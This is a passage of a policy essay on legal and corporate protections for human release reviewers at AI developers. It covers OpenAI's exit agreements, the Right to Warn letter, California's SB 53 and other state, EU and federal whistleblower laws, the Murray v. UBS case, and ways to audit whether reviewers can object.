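AIWI cites research by Kohn and others finding that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally, and warns that internal reporting may raise the risk of retaliation. This figure alone doesn't show that it does. If 95 of every 100 whistleblowers reported internally, and retaliation was equally common however they reported, internal reporters would account for 95% of the cases.

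Employees can file a report through Anthropic's channel from a personal device, even after leaving the company, and log in later to exchange messages without giving their names. The channel's weakness is that reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the October 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, that officer shared the final decision on deployment with the chief executive, so a reviewer might have been complaining to one of the people who had overruled her. Anthropic did promise that complaints about the officer's own conduct could go to the board.

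The channel also covers less whenever Anthropic relaxes the policy. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause, so a reviewer may no longer be able to report a failure to pause as a breach. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes a general forum for safety suggestions and an emergency alert system for harmful uses of Anthropic's services. The reviewer could still raise her concern in the forum, but it is poorly suited to accusations against an executive.

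### What other developers publish

Other developers offer much less to compare. In a survey of five developers, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI answered that it had a policy but hadn't published it, and the Chinese company Z.ai declined to answer. An earlier round, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), recorded xAI's reason that the policy applies only to its employees. But job candidates might want to read the policy before joining, and outsiders can't judge whether xAI's reviewers have any protection without seeing it. Google's public code of conduct bans retaliation, but it covers every kind of misconduct and wasn't written with release reviews in mind.

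The institute also scores companies on whether they state that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't be used to stop staff from raising safety concerns. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 in January 2026, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0. A zero means the company has published no such statement, which doesn't prove that it silences anyone.

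A good policy doesn't show that a channel works. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Karl Koch of AIWI asked companies to publish how often staff use their channels and how the reports turn out. OpenAI hadn't agreed to this by December 2025. But a company with no complaints might have no problems, or it might have frightened its staff out of complaining. It would help if companies also published how long each case took and how many of the people who complained still worked there two years later, combining several years if the numbers are small enough to identify someone.

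### OpenAI's exit agreements

A reviewer who gets no satisfactory answer may resign and want to explain why. Until May 2024, a former OpenAI employee who explained her resignation could have lost all her vested equity.

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them from ever criticising the company. They also couldn't reveal that the agreement existed. Staff who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, risked losing their vested equity. AIWI traces the practice back to 2017.

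Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. On 11 May he wrote in an online comment that the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wrote that he wanted to keep his "ability to criticize the company in the future", but wasn't yet sure what he would want to say.

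Even after his refusal, he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had accepted when he joined. He could say that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders, which a non-disparagement agreement would have forbidden, but he couldn't publish the test results of an unreleased model. A company has a legitimate interest in keeping those results confidential, but a much weaker claim to stop a former reviewer from saying that she thinks its decisions are reckless.

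Vox published an investigation of the agreements on 17 May. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and Sam Altman wrote the next day that the company wouldn't cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he hadn't known the agreements threatened this. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on the provisions. Altman may have signed a long legal document without taking in every clause, but that wouldn't reassure a reviewer who relied on him for protection.

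OpenAI told current and former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units". This may well be true, but it doesn't show that the threat to cancel them was harmless. If everyone signs the agreement, the company never has to carry out the threat, and because the agreement is secret, nobody learns how many people signed because of the threat.

OpenAI also dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard exit agreement and released former staff from theirs, except where the obligation was mutual. AIWI counts only five people who have said publicly that OpenAI released them, though by one estimate more than 500 signed. Most people would have no reason to announce their release, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise to release them.

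Anthropic's severance agreements had contained similar terms. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder, wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since June, wouldn't enforce the old ones and would let people reveal that they had signed. The Future of Life Institute relays a British MP's claim that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Meta, faced a $50,000 fine each time she breached an order not to disparage the company. Meta replied that she had signed her agreement voluntarily.

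A company can avoid most of this by showing reviewers its exit terms before hiring them and never making vested equity depend on signing anything later. If it pays extra severance for a promise not to insult former colleagues, the agreement should exempt safety concerns and let the employee tell people it exists.

### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two had worked at Google DeepMind, one of whom still did. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to:

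- stop using non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism about risks;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation;
- support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed.

The last request, to let employees go public when other routes have failed, is the most controversial. Without it, a company could set up a channel, ignore every report and still punish anyone who went public. But it would leave an employee to judge when the other routes had failed, and she couldn't undo the disclosure if she was wrong. A company could reduce the disagreement by setting a deadline for the board's answer and agreeing in advance on an outside body to decide whether the answer was adequate.

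Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the signatories' public charges thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail, so the public couldn't tell whether the signatories had strong evidence they weren't free to share or only a general unease. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was important, and pointed to the anonymous reporting line it had opened that April.

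In July 2024, whistleblowers took a related complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In a press release for the law firm behind the complaint, Luskin (2024) alleged that OpenAI's contracts illegally kept employees from raising concerns with federal authorities. This was a more serious charge than preventing public criticism. An SEC rule prohibits impeding people from contacting the commission about possible securities violations, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

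OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Five senators asked Altman to confirm that no remaining term could penalise people for raising concerns. The SEC hasn't announced any action, so it is unclear whether it investigated or whether the contracts broke its rule. OpenAI's current policy allows staff to contact regulators and Congress without telling the company first.

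### What staff may tell outside safety researchers

A reviewer can't rely on her right to speak to colleagues or authorities when she contacts outside safety researchers, such as those at METR or Redwood Research, because they are neither. In its introduction to the January 2026 policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which remains forbidden except in legally protected disclosures. The policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. It doesn't explain who can authorise a disclosure, or whether permission to work with an organisation covers everything a researcher needs to tell that organisation.

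The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 wrote in an open letter that their former colleagues were now "unclear on where they stand". In the letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. OpenAI called its policies clear. In a statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it added that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations and that it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Both sides could be partly right, since a policy can state clearly whether staff may send someone a file without making clear whether they may discuss its contents.

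The terms OpenAI agreed with its embedded assessors in November settle some of this, at least for Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to thezvi. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is a sensible compromise because it keeps an employee's mistake from becoming a published finding and makes a refusal somewhat embarrassing for OpenAI.

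The rule on who may talk to assessors is harder to defend. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, HeadTopics reports. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to share a useful technical detail, but a reviewer who is afraid of her manager can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo without OpenAI finding out.

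OpenAI could protect its trade secrets later, by checking the assessors' draft report before publication. Any employee could talk to the assessors in confidence, and the assessors would have to keep what they heard secret until that check was done. The company would then see what they wanted to publish without learning who had told them. However, more people would know the secrets, and a leak would be harder to trace. OpenAI could limit these risks by choosing only a few assessors and having them work on its premises.

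For other outside contacts, a company could sort information by how much harm a leak would do:

| Information | Whom a reviewer may tell | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Published research, her own opinions, and how the review procedure works | Anyone | None |
| Unpublished test results and safeguard failures | Named organisations that have signed a confidentiality agreement | She uses an approved channel |
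| The design of an unreleased model | Named people at those organisations | She has written permission for the subject, which covers later conversations too |
| Model weights, customer data and working attack methods | Nobody, unless the company arranges secure access | The security team supervises the access |

None of these limits would apply to legally protected disclosures. The approved channel should be encrypted and keep its messages for a fixed period, so that a reviewer accused of leaking can show what she wrote.

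The hardest cases are those in which the secret design is itself the source of the risk. If a company designs a model that hides more of its reasoning, an outside expert needs to know something about the design to judge the risk, but a competitor would want the same information. A rule against discussing architecture would protect the secret but also prevent the safety discussion. Unless the company names at least one outside expert whom staff can tell, only people who depend on the company will assess the risk.

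Staff will also have questions about cases the table doesn't cover. A named person should answer them in writing by the end of the next working day, and the company shouldn't discipline anyone for following that advice, even if it later decides the advice was wrong. If the company tightens a rule, the new version should apply only to conversations after the announcement.

The company can test whether its confidentiality rules are clear before anyone's job depends on them. It could describe ten invented conversations to 20 researchers, their managers and the security team, and ask each person separately which ones the rules allow. If the security team would dismiss someone for a conversation that half the researchers think is allowed, the company should rewrite the rule.

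## Using the law before and after a penalty

A company can rewrite its own promise to protect reviewers, but a law is harder to change, and a court can order the company to obey it. Most whistleblower laws, however, protect people who report that someone has broken a law, and few laws forbid releasing a dangerous model. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether any law protects her if she tells her manager not to release a model whose release would be dangerous but lawful.

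In most American states, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid. If no law covers an employee's report, she may have no claim even if everyone agrees she was dismissed for it. Whether she has a claim depends on where she works, what she has signed and how quickly she acts. What follows is not legal advice, and she should ask an employment lawyer about her own case.

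### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the law that best fits a release reviewer. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its whistleblower chapter covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents are mainly catastrophes, models that escape control and hurt someone, harmful thefts of model weights, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

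A reviewer who tests whether a model can help make biological weapons clearly qualifies under this chapter. An engineer who notices the same danger while fixing the billing system probably doesn't, and neither does a contractor. Ryan Beiermeister, whom OpenAI dismissed after she opposed ChatGPT's adult mode, would have had trouble using the chapter because her objections concerned a different kind of harm.

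The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the same law's transparency rules. Her belief can be wrong as long as it was reasonable.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must cause the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Information that anyone could already find elsewhere doesn't count, and neither does a fall in share value.

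The 50-person threshold concerns the size of the harm, and the law sets no minimum probability beyond "foreseeable and material". A reviewer could therefore be protected for reporting a 5% chance of 10,000 deaths, but could not be for reporting a 90% chance of 40 deaths. This gives a reviewer who fears retaliation a reason to exaggerate. If she expects 40 casualties, writing "dozens, possibly more than 50" is legally safer for her but makes her report less useful to the people deciding on the release.

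A reviewer can also report the company for breaking its own safety framework, however small the expected harm. SB 53 requires developers with revenue above $500 million a year to publish a framework and comply with it, so breaking the framework also breaks the law. This doesn't help her if the framework permits the override, as OpenAI's does. A company that makes its framework vaguer therefore also weakens its reviewers' legal protection, whether or not it means to.

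The law protects an employee's reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. So an ordinary review sent to her manager can count as a protected report. The list doesn't include METR or journalists.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They have to give each person who makes a report monthly updates, and share the reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report. These requirements are stricter than voluntary policies that promise an update only when practical, but they don't include an independent investigator.

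If the company retaliates, she can sue for damages, an injunction and her lawyers' fees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The injunction may be the most valuable, because a court can grant it before trial if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge has to consider whether the penalty would frighten her colleagues, and the order stays in force while the company appeals. It can't prevent the company from disciplining her for unrelated misconduct. The law's fines of up to $1 million are for breaking the transparency rules, and only the attorney general can seek them.

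### California's general whistleblower law

The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be a violation of a law or regulation, whether to the government, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct it. The protection isn't limited to safety staff or to AI companies.

Section 1102.5 protects a disclosure "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", so a company can't argue that a reviewer who writes a negative report is doing her job rather than blowing the whistle. SB 53 has no such phrase, but it defines the people it covers by their job of assessing risk, so excluding the reports they write as part of that job would make little sense.

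Her manager may also say that he already knew about the problem. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.*, an employee had complained to a nightclub's owner about unpaid wages. The California Supreme Court confirmed that the law covers internal complaints and held that a complaint counts even if the person who receives it already knows about the violation.

A release can be dangerous without being illegal, so a reviewer who reports the danger may not be protected. The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2023), includes an optional passage stating that the law doesn't protect someone who reports a policy she thinks is "merely unwise". She doesn't have to cite a particular statute in her report, but she must reasonably believe that the company is breaking one. The rule is stricter if she refuses to take part, for instance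 by declining to sign an approval, because she must then show that taking part would actually have broken the law.

SB 53 makes section 1102.5 more useful. The billing engineer isn't a covered employee under SB 53, but if she tells her manager that the company is breaking its published safety framework, she is reporting a violation of state law, and section 1102.5 protects her.

The law doesn't stop an employer from acting against someone who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets, so a company could say that it dismissed a reviewer for what she revealed rather than for what she reported. The penalty is at most $10,000 per violation and goes to the employee. She can seek other remedies too, but $10,000 would do little to reassure a reviewer who could lose $2 million in unvested shares.

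A 2023 California bill introduced a presumption of retaliation when an employer penalises someone within 90 days of protected activity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497* (2023), an analysis of the bill, ties the presumption to the equal-pay law and to section 98.6, which protects people who exercise their rights under the labour code. Section 1102.5, the whistleblower law, doesn't contain it, although advocates sometimes describe the presumption as if it applied to reports generally. A lawyer might argue that section 98.6 also protects whistleblowers, but a reviewer shouldn't rely on that argument.

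### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that most states, with the exception of New York, protect only reports of legal violations. Section 740 of New York's labour law also protects an employee who tells a supervisor about an activity of her employer that she reasonably believes poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not reporting it is part of her job. The law covers former employees and many independent contractors too. A reviewer in New York who writes "do not release" because a lawful model could hurt people therefore has a good claim to protection, and does not have to show that the model puts 50 people at risk.

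Illinois is another exception. Since January 2025, its Whistleblower Act has protected employees who tell a supervisor, in good faith, about a practice that poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety.

These laws mainly help people who work in those states. A reviewer in San Francisco normally can't choose to use New York's law instead, so two reviewers who signed the same report from different offices could have different rights. Reviewers may also have more breaches to report because of Illinois's frontier safety law and New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

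In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Each country applies the directive through its own laws. It protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported, including in internal reports, and treats conduct that defeats a rule's purpose as a breach even if the conduct is technically legal. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A reviewer in Paris who reports that her company hasn't mitigated such a risk may therefore be reporting a breach, while a colleague in California who reports the same thing would only be giving an opinion.

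The directive also makes it easier to prove retaliation. Once an employee shows that she made a protected report and suffered a penalty, the employer has to prove that it had proper grounds. Unlike most American laws, the directive lets her go public in some circumstances, such as when the official channels have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

Some countries go further than the directive. In Ireland, where OpenAI has a subsidiary, the law protects a report that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered. It doesn't protect reports of problems that the worker is employed to detect, as a reviewer is, unless the employer itself caused the problem.

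### Who has to prove what

A reviewer who made a protected report still has to connect it to the penalty. Both SB 53 and section 1102.5, along with several federal laws, require her to show that the report was a "contributing factor". The leading case on that test is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), whose plaintiff, Trevor Murray, had a job much like a release reviewer's.

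Murray wrote reports on securities backed by commercial mortgages for customers of the bank UBS. Regulations required him to certify that his reports were independent and reflected his own views. He said that two leaders of the bank's trading desk pressed him to write reports that suited their business. He complained to his supervisor, who told him not to alienate the desk. UBS dismissed him in 2012, about a month after his second complaint, although he had recently received a strong performance review. The bank said it was cutting thousands of jobs to save money.

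Murray sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected securities violations or fraud on shareholders. The two sides in such a case have to prove things in a fixed order:

1. The employee shows that she made a protected report and that the employer then penalised her.
2. She shows that the report probably contributed to the penalty. It doesn't have to be the main reason.
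3. If she succeeds, the employer has to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have imposed the same penalty if she had never made the report.

The employer has to meet a higher standard of proof than the employee. Suppose the jurors are sure that an employee's report contributed to her dismissal, but think there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway. If the company only had to show that this was more likely than not, it would win. It probably loses, because it has to show this by clear and convincing evidence, and a 60% chance isn't enough.

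An appeals court overturned Murray's first victory because the trial judge hadn't told the jury that he needed to prove "retaliatory intent". The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that an employee has to show that her employer treated her worse because of her report, but not that anyone felt hostile towards her. Replacing a reviewer because launches go more smoothly without her can therefore be retaliation, even if her manager likes her and admires her work.

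The case then went back to the same appeals court, the Second Circuit, which overturned the verdict again in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), with one of the three judges dissenting. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The majority held that the complaint must actually have helped cause the dismissal. It gave the example of a company that consults a lawyer before dismissing a whistleblower. The whistleblower's report has affected the process, but the company may have decided on the dismissal for other reasons.

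During the trial, the jurors asked whether they should consider only the person with the final say or also someone who had merely thought "I'm not fighting for him." The trial judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew about the complaints had influenced the decision because of them. Anyone investigating a reviewer's dismissal has to ask the same question.

After the second reversal, UBS didn't have to pay the $903,300 verdict or $1.77 million in legal bills, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), Murray told the Supreme Court that eight other federal appeals courts used the broader definition. Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the court refused to hear his appeal. The refusal doesn't settle which definition is right, so a federal case may depend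 on where the employee sues. California's courts interpret California's laws and don't have to follow the narrower reading.

Murray had by then spent 13 years on a case that he had won before a jury and once in the Supreme Court, and he still hadn't secured the award. (Claims Journal dates the jury's verdict to 2020, but Bloomberg Tax's *UBS Whistle-Blower Retaliation Win Overturned on Appeal* (2022) dates it to 2017, which fits his lawyer's recollection better.)

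Unlike AI reviewers, he was also covered by a regulation that required his research to be independent, so he could report the pressure itself as a violation, whether or not his view of the mortgage market was correct. If a law required release reviewers to certify that their recommendations were their own, a reviewer whose manager pressured her could also report a violation, even if the model turned out to be safe.

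Anthropic's staff may have gained some protection under Sarbanes-Oxley when the company listed in November 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the law can cover employees of listed companies with AI products, but only for reports about matters such as securities or shareholder fraud. A warning that a model could help poison people doesn't qualify, though it might if the warning were that the company had told investors the model passed safety tests that it had failed.

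### The federal AI whistleblower bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill much of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with colleagues from both parties on 15 May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Reports to a supervisor would be protected. LawAI thinks the bill's most important feature is that whistleblowers wouldn't have to point to a broken law.

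Courts have decades of experience with that phrase, because it is already in the law protecting federal government employees. They have looked at how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how bad it would be. A careful reviewer includes all three in her report anyway. A vague warning that AI is moving too fast probably wouldn't qualify, but a warning of a 20% chance that a particular model would injure people within months might.

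An employee would first complain to the Labor Department. If it hadn't decided within 180 days, she could take the company to federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first. Arbitration is usually private, so banning forced arbitration would also make the public more likely to learn how a company had treated its reviewers.

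The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for bringing a claim. But under the bill, the initial complaint follows the procedure in an aviation whistleblower law, which normally allows only 90 days. A reviewer who relied on the six years could lose her right to sue by missing the 90-day deadline. Congress could prevent this by also stating a deadline for the complaint in the bill.

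The bill's supporters have found other gaps. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that the company could cite almost any response as a defence. This is especially difficult for a release reviewer, who writes her warning before the company has had time to respond. If her manager fires her the same afternoon, the company could argue that it hadn't yet failed to do anything. She would reply that she reasonably believed a launch plan with weak safeguards was already an inadequate response, and a court would have to decide.

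Gitau and colleagues also point out that the bill doesn't cover violations of state law. A reviewer who reported a breach of SB 53 might have no federal protection unless she also described a substantial danger. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* recommends covering reports that a company has broken its own safety protocols. The bill may also not cover researchers at outside evaluators, such as METR, because they don't work for the developer whose model they test.

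Double back pay might only replace a dismissed engineer's normal pay if a court leaves out her equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Doubling only the cash would give her about $557,000 for a year's lost pay, and doubling the equity too would give her about twice that. Courts haven't settled how to treat unvested shares in these cases, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity.

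They would also allow injunctions before a final decision, protect people whose visas depend on their employer, and ban agreements that discourage reporting. The ban would help employees who never report because they wrongly believe that a contract forbids it. Their most contentious proposal is to protect some disclosures to the public, for instance when official channels have failed. Companies could reasonably worry that an employee will misjudge a danger and publish details that help a competitor or an attacker.

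In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the standalone bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. The Legal 500 reports that the standalone bill was still pending on 5 November.

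*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating the contents of the defence bill as of 1 December. The whistleblower amendment could still become law as part of that bill, but reviewers can't rely on it yet. If Congress passes neither version before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress.

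Congress could also weaken existing protection. A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of one of its authors (quoted in Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lau and colleagues cite a report that a revised version would override only less strict state laws. Reviewers in California should check whether any final version keeps SB 53's whistleblower chapter.

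### One warning under seven laws

Suppose a reviewer at a large AI developer estimates a 20% chance that a new model will help someone carry out a poisoning that kills or seriously injures 30 people. She tells only her manager. The company releases the model, breaking no law or framework that she knows of, and dismisses her a month later. When a particular place's laws are discussed, assume that she works there.

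| Law | Does it protect her report? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably not, because 30 is below the threshold | She expects more than 50 casualties, or reports a breach of the company's framework |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Probably not, because she reports a danger and not a violation | She reasonably believes that the release is illegal |
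| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Probably | The company shows that her fear was unreasonable or too vague |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Probably | As in New York, though Illinois looks at her good faith |
| EU directive and AI Act | Possibly | She ties the danger to a duty that the AI Act imposes on the developer |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | No, because the report isn't about investors | A listed company misled its shareholders about the risk |
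| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passes it | Probably | The company persuades a court that it responded appropriately |

This reviewer may therefore have no whistleblower claim at OpenAI's or Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, even though she did what the company hired her to do. If the same model endangered 60 people instead of 30, SB 53 would probably protect her. California could protect reviewers in her position by adopting New York's standard.

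Even where a law protects her report, she would still have to connect it to her dismissal.

### Financial rewards

Whistleblowers can receive money under some American laws. If a person's information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC can give them between 10% and 30% of the money collected. Under the False Claims Act, a person can sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of the money recovered. The Legal 500 notes that the AI whistleblower bill offers no reward.

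Neither programme would pay a reviewer just for opposing a dangerous release. She would need evidence of wrongdoing such as a false statement to investors, or a claim to a government customer that the company knew its model didn't meet. The SEC also restricts rewards for people whose main job is compliance or internal audit, and a company could argue that this describes a release reviewer. A separate ban on retaliation under the SEC's programme protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so telling a manager isn't enough.

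A large reward could help a reviewer who expects never to work in the industry again. If the SEC collected $50 million, she would get between $5 million and $15 million, more than many reviewers would lose in shares. But the reward would also give her a financial interest in finding wrongdoing, and the company would use that to attack her evidence. A law that paid reviewers for blocking models would replace one conflict of interest with another. Compensating them fully for their losses from retaliation would remove much of the fear without creating that problem.

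### Before a penalty and in the weeks after

A reviewer can strengthen her legal position before any penalty, mostly by writing a better report. "I'm not comfortable with this launch" gives a court little to assess. She could instead write who might be hurt, how many people, how likely she thinks it is and why, and name any part of the safety framework that the release would violate. She should send this to someone with authority to act on it, and keep her estimate the same whether or not it reaches a legal threshold, because an inflated number would damage her credibility both in the review and in court.

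An employee who forwards confidential test results to her personal email gives the company a separate reason to dismiss her. It is usually safer to write down the documents' titles and dates and who has them, because her lawyer can demand the documents in a lawsuit. A federal law protects people from liability for showing trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or a government official to report a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't clearly cover disclosures about a danger that breaks no law, so she should describe the problem to her lawyer in general terms before handing over any files.

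If the company penalises her, she should speak to a lawyer within days. Someone using Sarbanes-Oxley has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, while New York allows two years to sue. In California, she may want to ask quickly for a temporary injunction, because a judge will find it easier to return her to a team she left last week than to one that has already replaced her. She shouldn't sign a severance agreement until the lawyer has checked which claims she would give up.

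A company that wants to dismiss a reviewer for real misconduct should put its evidence on file before it decides, because it would need those records to meet the "clear and convincing" standard. Companies without such records may settle even when the dismissal was justified.

### What a court can't give back

A court can order the company to pay a reviewer, and sometimes to take her back, but it can't restore her part in the release decision. Suppose she warns about a model in June 2027, loses her job in July and wins her case in 2030. By then, the company has probably replaced the model several times, and any harm it was going to cause people has already happened. Even an early injunction would usually protect her job without stopping the launch, because the whistleblower laws deal with how the company treated her, not whether the model is safe.

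Her access is also hard to restore. A judge can order the company to restore her title and salary, but will have more trouble making colleagues share odd results with her informally or invite her to early discussions of the next model. If they leave her out, she may need a second lawsuit to prove that this was retaliation too. A reviewer who returns after two years also has to learn how the new models work, and a manager can truthfully say that someone else now knows them better.

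A court's judgment may not repair her reputation either. Other companies can find her name in the court records, and a hiring manager who wants a launch without internal objections may pass over her without giving a reason. If she settles, the agreement may keep the evidence secret, so people who heard the accusation against her never learn whether it was true.

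## Checking from outside whether reviewers can say no

A court usually examines a release review only after a reviewer has lost something and sued. A board committee, an auditor or a regulator can examine it earlier, while the company can still fix the procedure. They can't observe a reviewer's fear directly, but the review's dates and drafts and the reviewers' careers tend to show signs of it.

An outside checker should ask about every release over several years, because a company that chooses the examples will probably choose its best ones.

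### What to ask for

An auditor can learn most by comparing the reviewer's original recommendation with the version her leaders received. Engineers fix faults while a review is under way, so honest changes should lean towards approval. Suppose 12 of 40 recommendations changed between the two versions, and 11 of those 12 became more favourable to the release. If changes were equally likely to go either way, a result at least that favourable would come up about three times in 1,000, but fixes could explain the imbalance. The auditor should therefore set aside the changes that followed a fix or a new test and ask who wanted the others. The auditor still won't catch a reviewer who softened her finding before writing the first draft.

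The signed override record gives each leader's reasons for rejecting a reviewer's advice. A company may have no overrides because its leaders talked reviewers out of their objections first, and one with five overrides in 40 releases may have braver reviewers. The auditor therefore learns more from checking whether the reasons held up than from counting overrides. For example, if a chief executive promised to withdraw a model once attacks on it passed a certain level, the auditor should find that someone was counting the attacks.

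Outsiders should count a review's length from the day the reviewers could use the final model. Otherwise, a manager can open a three-week review on 1 March, supply a working model on the 17th, and leave the reviewers less than a week. A long review can also mislead, since the finished report may have sat unread for most of that time.

Outsiders can compare reviewers who objected to a release with similar colleagues to see whether the objectors' pay, duties or prospects suffered afterwards. The comparison needs to include unvested shares. Counting only departures misses a reviewer who keeps her job but is never assigned another important model. Looking only at pay can hide retaliation or wrongly suggest it, because an objector may get a large raise for good work or a small one for poor work.

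Confidential interviews can explain what the records leave unclear. The auditor should meet everyone on a small team, for about the same length of time, so that an appointment doesn't mark anyone as a critic. She should also interview people who have left. Some will have a grudge and some will be protecting their remaining shares, so she should look for documents that support what they tell her. She has to see people alone, because few reviewers would admit to being afraid in front of a company observer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that AI companies and evaluators have discussed letting company employees observe embedded teams at work, to prevent leaks.

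An anonymous survey reaches people who would never agree to an interview, but like an anonymous hotline, it does little to hide the members of a three-person team. Randomised response helps a little. Each person privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers honestly if it lands tails, so a "yes" reveals little about the person who gave it. If 60% of the staff answer "yes" when asked whether they have softened a finding out of fear, the true share is about 20%, because the coin accounts for 50 points and the honest answers for the other ten. But the coin adds so much noise that with 60 people, the true share could plausibly be anything from zero to 45%. Narrowing that range to between 14% and 26% would take about 1,000 release reviewers, more than any company has.

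### When nobody has objected

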